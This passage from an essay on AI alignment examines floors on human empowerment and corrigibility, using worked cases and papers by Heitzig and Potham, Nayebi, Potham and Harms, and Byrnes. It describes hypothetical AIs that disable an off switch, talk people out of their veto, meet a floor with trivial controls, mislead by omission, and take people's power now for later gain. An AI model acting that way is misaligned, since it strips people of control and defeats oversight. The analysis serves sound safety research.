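| Her discounted average is at least 2 bits | Yes, the average is 3.85 | No power for 68 years, then 4 bits for ever |
| Her expected total shortfall is at most 5 | Yes, the total is 4.9 | No power for two years |
| Her expected power is at least 2 bits in every year | No | Each year, a one-in-three chance of no power and otherwise 3 bits |
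| She certainly has at least 2 bits in every year | No | 2 bits for 68 years, then 4 bits for ever |

Limiting the shortfall is better than limiting the average, because a year at 4 bits doesn't cancel a year at 1. But it still allows the five years. If the budget is zero, this is equivalent to a limit on every step. *FISAR* (2020) points out that one can do this by counting every breach as 1 and every other step as 0, and requiring the undiscounted total over a finite run to be 0.

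The strictest form is usually impossible to satisfy, since nobody can promise that a person will never fall ill. Another of the seven forms limits the probability that she ever falls below the minimum. Suppose illness alone has a 1 per cent chance of pushing her below it each year. Over 50 years the chance is about 40 per cent, so the AI could not meet a limit of 5 per cent.

The AI also needs a way to keep to the limit. Zhao and colleagues describe systems with two layers, where one proposes actions that serve the task and the other corrects unsafe ones. In one such method, the system draws new actions until a learned safety estimate accepts one. If the estimate wrongly accepts one harmful plan in twenty, and the AI proposes only harmful plans because they score highest, it takes twenty proposals on average for one to get through. Methods that guarantee safety throughout training typically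 either explore very cautiously from a safe start or need good prior knowledge of how the world responds, which nobody has for a person's whole life.

### Outcomes or the AI's own acts

An outcome floor guarantees the woman at least 2 bits in every year, whatever might cause a shortfall, while an act floor only forbids the AI from pushing her below 2 bits. The difference matters in the danger case, where her well will run dry after 20 years unless the AI rations her water for five years.

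| Case | Outcome floor of 1 bit | Outcome floor of 2 bits | Act floor of 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Allows the restriction | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Danger | Requires rationing | No plan meets it | Forbids rationing |
| Consent | Allows it | Allows it, since she can cancel | Allows it, since she can cancel |

No outcome floor alone gives the right answer in both the investment case and the danger case. It would have to be above 1 bit to protect her savings, but no higher than 1 bit to allow the rationing. The act floor, much like one of Nozick's side constraints, protects her savings but lets her lose the farm.

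A floor can still push the AI towards milder methods. If ten years at 2 bits saved as much water as five years at 1 bit, an outcome floor of 2 bits would require the milder plan, and the act floor would permit it. Dworkin also favours milder methods, but he demands the least restrictive one that works, whereas a floor only rules out plans that are too harsh.

The line between acts and outcomes becomes less clear as the AI takes on more work. If it already runs the pump, pumping the well dry is something it does. When an AI manages a household's money, water and heating, very few of its choices are pure omissions, so an act floor comes close to an outcome floor.

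### Reduced compared with what?

An act floor needs a baseline against which the AI can judge whether it has reduced the woman's power. The same problem arises in research on side effects, which tries to stop an AI from changing more of the world than its task requires. Heitzig and Potham mention two measures from this research, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Both measure what an AI's actions put out of the AI's own reach. If the AI locks a room and keeps the key, it can still reach the room, but the woman can't.

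Three baselines seem natural, and each has a serious gap:

- **Her power when the AI started.** In the investment case this is 3 bits, so the AI can't take her savings. But if her own work later brings her to 5 bits, the AI can take 2 of them without counting a reduction. It also has to answer for the dry well, which it didn't cause.
- **The world without the AI.** This protects what she would have gained by herself. But without the AI she would have had nothing after year 20. If the AI saves the farm, it can then take all 3 bits from her for ever, and by this baseline she has lost nothing.
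- **Doing nothing this year.** The AI can't take her savings, because she would keep 3 bits this year if it did nothing. But suppose it has already taken them and the lock renews itself. Doing nothing now leaves her at 1 bit, so the AI has no duty to give anything back.

The last of these is probably the best protection against the AI taking power, but it needs a separate rule that makes the AI return the power it holds. It must also forbid small reductions, because an AI that may take a tenth of a bit each year can bring her from 3 bits to 1 in twenty years.

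Even a well-chosen baseline can discourage help. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility preservation to an AI that can't see the whole state of the world. The AI has a list of side goals, each scored between 0 and 1, and its penalty is the average absolute change in those scores:

*penalty = the average, over all side goals, of | expected score now − expected score after the action |*

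Suppose one side goal is a working off switch and another is a well with water in it. The AI leaves the switch alone and repairs the well, which raises the well's score from 0.4 to 0.9. The penalty is 0.25, the same as if the AI had lowered that score by the same amount. Counting only losses would make more sense for a floor on human power.

Nayebi also assumes that the world stays as it is if the AI does nothing. That assumption fits a single decision about a switch, but the woman's well drains even if the AI does nothing. Over many years, the AI would have to predict what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

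### Whose minimum?

Suppose an AI looks after a hundred women with 3 bits of empowerment each, and the floor requires their average to be at least 2 bits. The AI can then take everything from 33 of them, which leaves an average of 2.01.

Heitzig and Potham's aggregate power, P, does better because it gives extra weight to people with little power. Suppose P must stay at least as high as if all hundred women had 2 bits. The AI can still leave 14 of them with nothing when the inequality parameter xi is 1, and four when xi is 2. Protecting every woman requires a separate floor for each.

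Separate floors are harder to satisfy, especially when they apply to outcomes. Many people alive today have so few options that they would already be below an outcome floor. The AI would have to help them before it did anything else, and it could take power from people with 3 bits until they had 2. The woman with the savings would again lose options without being asked, this time for a stranger's benefit, though some would call that fair redistribution. An act floor for each person avoids this but leaves the worst-off where they are.

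### When no plan meets the floor

Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI may be unable to satisfy a rule that long-run human power must never fall. Ageing alone can lower that power. A woman with 50 years left to live and a constant 3 bits of power has 150 bit-years ahead of her, and a year later she has 147, whatever the AI does.

A per-period floor has the same problem whenever someone is bound to fall below it, as in the danger case with an outcome floor of 2 bits. The designers therefore need a fallback rule, and different rules lead to very different behaviour. The table applies four of them to the danger case and two others. In one, treatment would take away the ill woman's only bit for a year and then give her 4 bits for life. In the other, a woman has 1.9 bits, just short of the floor, and the AI could take all of this away for five years and then give her 2 bits for ever.

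| If no plan meets the floor | The dry well | The treatment | The woman with 1.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | She loses the farm | She stays ill | Leaves her alone |
| Make the worst year as good as possible | Rations the water | Refuses to treat her | Leaves her alone |
| Make the total shortfall as small as possible | Rations the water | Treats her | Takes everything for five years |
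| Ask her, and wait for the answer | Her choice | Her choice | Her choice |

The last woman loses everything for five years under the smallest-shortfall rule because a permanent shortfall of 0.1 bits adds up to 10, while five years with nothing adds up to about 9.8. The floor doesn't protect people who are already below it, and for them, the people with the least power to spare, this rule again allows the AI to trade present power for later power.

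Asking the person seems the best default. It works poorly when they can't answer, for example because they are unconscious, or when the floor fails for many people who would give different answers.

### Life at the minimum

A floor of 2 bits protects only the part of a person's power below 2 bits. The woman in the investment case has 3 bits, so the AI can still hold her at 2. If it maximises the plain sum, it would do so for up to 68 years to give her 4 bits afterwards.

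The floor can make the waiting longer. Without a floor, the AI that keeps finding new investments on the same terms, each requiring five more lean years for one extra bit, stops after 90 years. With a floor of 2 bits, she gives up less power in each lean year, so the AI stops only after 95 years.

Combining the floor with the even formula shortens the restriction. When eta, the aversion to uneven power over time, is 1, the AI holds her at 2 bits for at most 40 years instead of 68. When eta is 2, it does so for at most 22 years. The floor prevents deep cuts, so the designers don't need the very high eta that makes an AI overprotective and hard to pause. But the AI could still impose a mild restriction for 20 years unless the floor is close to what she has now.

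The AI can also meet a floor by giving people trivial kinds of control. In the investment case, the woman has 1 bit during the restriction. If the AI gives her a lamp that she can switch on or off, and the measure counts the lamp's state as a possible goal, she gains another bit. That meets the floor, so the AI can take her savings. This works because the measure depends on which goals are listed, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that whoever lists them can distort it, for example by dividing some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. That prevents this kind of distortion, but it also guarantees that the lamp's state counts as a goal.

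The designers could instead set a separate floor for each thing that matters, such as her money, movement, contact with other people and ability to stop the AI. The lamp would then be useless to the AI. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and Heitzig and Potham note that compiling lists of fundamental capabilities is difficult. A short list would still be much easier to agree on than a full account of what people want.

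### Restrictions a person can cancel

A floor needs no special exception for the consent case, because a woman who can cancel the restriction keeps nearly all her measured power. Suppose two outcomes are open to her now, and six more open up one step after she cancels. Her discount factor, gamma_h, is 0.99, so her capability is 1 for each of the two and 0.99 for each of the six. The measure squares these numbers (zeta is 2) and adds them:

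*I = log₂(2 × 1² + 6 × 0.99²) = log₂ 7.88 ≈ 2.98 bits*

Without the restriction she would have 3 bits, so she loses about 0.02. If she couldn't cancel, she would have 1 bit.

This is reassuring as long as cancelling is quick and certain. The next table shows what happens to her measured power when cancelling is slow or uncertain. Each step can stand for a day, and the six outcomes must still be possible within the year.

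| How she can cancel | Her measured power |
|---|---|
| It works after one step | 2.98 bits |
| It works after 10 steps | 2.79 bits |
| It works after 50 steps | 2.07 bits |
| It takes one step but works only 6 times in 10 | 2.04 bits |
| She can't cancel | 1 bit |

Every version except the last meets a floor of 2 bits. An AI could therefore take her savings without asking, give her a cancellation form that takes seven weeks or gets lost four times in ten, and still meet the floor. The remedy is to require that cancelling always works within, say, a day. Her power then stays close to what it was before, and the AI can still propose long plans as long as she can leave them.

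A few useful restrictions can't guarantee a person a minimum of control in every period. A patient under anaesthetic can't cancel an operation halfway through, and Odysseus needed ropes that would hold even when he asked to be released. The AI would need the person's permission before imposing restrictions like these.

### Control of the AI as a floor

People could also set a floor on their control of the AI itself, so that they can pause it, correct it and refuse what it proposes, whatever it plans. This floor is easier to check than one measured in bits, because people can test whether a pause button works. It also directly forbids the robot in Heitzig and Potham's model from disabling the button, which it does when the robot's help is valuable enough.

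The strongest proposal of this kind, in Potham and Harms's *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), is to build AI systems whose "sole, overriding objective" is to empower designated people, the "principals", to guide and correct them. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct, pause or shut it down and doesn't work against them. An AI with this objective would accept shutdown or a change of goals without resistance, acquire resources only when the principals direct it to, and ask for advice before any irreversible step. If the woman is the principal, it wouldn't take her savings on its own initiative.

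Two of their examples show how it would behave in something like the danger case:

- The AI notices an open refrigerator door. It can't tell whether the person left it open on purpose. Closed doors can be opened again, but spoiled food can't be restored, so it closes the door and tells the person what it has done.
- The person orders the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry. If the AI gives the good cans to a food bank instead, Potham and Harms count this as a failure, because it is pursuing something other than the person's control.

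On the farm, the AI might turn down the pump for an hour, tell the woman that the well is running low, and turn the pump up again if she says so. Warning her and then letting her decide is close to what Mill would want.

Potham and Harms present a research plan that proposes tests on models of increasing size, but they report no results. Also, if a company is the principal and the woman is only a customer, the AI has no reason of its own to protect her savings from the company. Harms acknowledges this danger in his earlier overview, *CAST*, which calls corrigible AI "extremely vulnerable to misuse" and says that the most capable systems should answer only to wise representatives. The 2025 paper asks for certified principals, audits and technical limits on some harmful actions that would apply whatever the principal orders. Those limits are sensible, but human control would then no longer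 be the only consideration.

Making human control an AI's aim, even its only aim, doesn't by itself guarantee a minimum of control in every period. If the AI adds up people's control over it across time, it could reduce that control now to increase it later. This problem led Harms to consider giving weight only to the present. Deference has to hold at each moment, as the word "unconditional" in their list of requirements suggests.

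### Putting deference first

Nayebi shows one way to build such a priority into an AI that also has other work to do. He first proves that an AI that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can't be corrigible in every environment. His AI therefore has five separate aims, in this order:

1. Deference: propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
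3. Saying only true things.
4. Avoiding side effects.
5. Doing the task.

The AI adds up its scores on all five, but each higher aim has a large enough weight to override the ones below it. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any side effect that counts lowers the side-effect score by at least half a point. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. If the AI acts without waiting, its deference score falls from +1 to −1, which lowers its total by 20. Waiting already gives it a full score for the off switch, so it could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from side effects and 2 from the task. That is 19 in all, so the AI always waits.

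This works only because the task score has a limit. An AI whose task is to raise human power over a long future can have a far larger score at stake. If the score ran from −100 to 100, the weight on deference would have to rise from 10 to about 700. With no limit, no fixed weight would be enough, and a plan with a high enough score could again override the person. Designers who want a guaranteed minimum should let the AI use the task score only to choose among actions that already satisfy the higher aims.

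The guarantee also weakens when the AI learns its aims from data, as it would in practice. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of failure that rises in proportion to the errors in the AI's learning and planning. With the weights above and a combined error of 0.01, the limit is about 3 per cent for a single decision, which is far from a guarantee for an AI that makes thousands of decisions a day. He extends the result to many steps and to new AI systems that the AI creates. But he also proves that no general method can decide whether an AI that someone has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible. Auditors can check this efficiently only for a limited number of steps, so people would have to keep checking that the minimum holds in every period.

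Most AI developers don't rank aims in this way. Harms wrote in 2024 that the leading companies were training their models towards a mixture of aims, such as being helpful, harmless and honest, without making corrigibility the goal. Nayebi similarly criticises methods that use human ratings or a written list of principles, because they merge all the rules into one learned score. A written rule against overriding people for their own good may then be only one consideration among many when it conflicts with the task. One reader of Harms's overview worried more that pure obedience would concentrate power in whoever the AI obeys. The reader thought training on written principles might lead to a better world if there are many powerful AI systems and they are not too hard to align.

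### Talking people out of their veto

Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, points out that an AI can avoid shutdown by disabling the off switch or by using its "silver tongue" on the person who would press it. A guaranteed minimum of control prevents only the first, because a person whom the AI has persuaded not to use the switch still has a working one. Similarly, in the consent case, an AI that may not take the woman's savings can try to get her to offer them.

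To forbid this, designers would need a rule that separates manipulation from good advice. Byrnes goes through the candidates and finds none that he could build into an AI:

- **Compare what she wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing.** Harms suggested this as a stopgap, and admitted that it would discourage harmless conversations. Byrnes objects that even plain facts change what people want. By this rule, telling the woman that her well is running dry would count as manipulation if it made her want to ration the water.
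- **Compare it with what she would conclude after unlimited time to think.** He finds this more promising but doesn't know how anyone would train an AI to aim at it.
- **Make the AI indifferent to what she ends up wanting.** An AI that doesn't care whether she understands the explanation will probably explain badly.
- **Limit the AI's impact.** Good advice can change a life as much as manipulation does.

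His deeper worry is that people's ideas about manipulation assume a kind of free will in which a person's wishes have no outside causes. The better an AI can predict someone, the harder it becomes to say which of their wishes are really their own. He also doubts that learned human judgement would be enough for the hypothetical AI he is writing about, which works like a human brain, because the AI could slowly shift that judgement. He declines to say whether this applies to language models.

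A rule that the AI must tell the truth would still let it mislead her by omission. Nayebi counts a message as truthful if every sentence in it is true, so the AI could describe the 4 bits she will have without mentioning that she can cancel. A practical floor would therefore also protect her access to other advice. If her bank, her family or a rival AI can always reach her and see the plan, she doesn't depend on the account of the AI seeking her agreement. This makes manipulation harder to carry out unnoticed, though it doesn't define manipulation.

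### Emergencies

An AI that always waits for permission will sometimes wait too long. For example, if a gas leak starts while a woman is asleep, the AI could shut off the supply but won't without an instruction. Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI can do harm on balance and that a beneficial one can fail to be corrigible. He shows that his own design does no harm on average if the person switches the AI off whenever letting it act looks worse to her than stopping it, and if the state of the world when the AI stops is not harmful on average. The gas leak fails the second condition because the harm happens when the AI stops.

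The danger case is less difficult than it looks, because the well has 20 years left and the AI can spend months asking, explaining and letting her measure the water. If she still refuses, a floor on her control means that she may lose the farm, but those months of waiting will have done almost no harm.

The designers could add an exception for fast emergencies. If the AI decides what counts as an emergency, the exception can defeat the guaranteed minimum, since an AI that maximises long-run human power will see a threat to that power in many ordinary choices. Governments' emergency powers have shown that such exceptions can grow. A safer exception would be short and easy to reverse, and would require the AI to tell the person at once. Under such a rule, an AI could shut off the gas for an hour and wake her. If it holds her at 1 bit instead of 3 for a day, she loses about 0.005 bit-years,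 compared with 10 over the five years in the investment case. The loss stays that small only if the AI can't renew the exception without her agreement.

She can also decide in advance what should happen in many emergencies, as people do when they install sprinklers or sign instructions for their doctors. The AI then has her permission when it acts, and she can withdraw that permission whenever there is no emergency.
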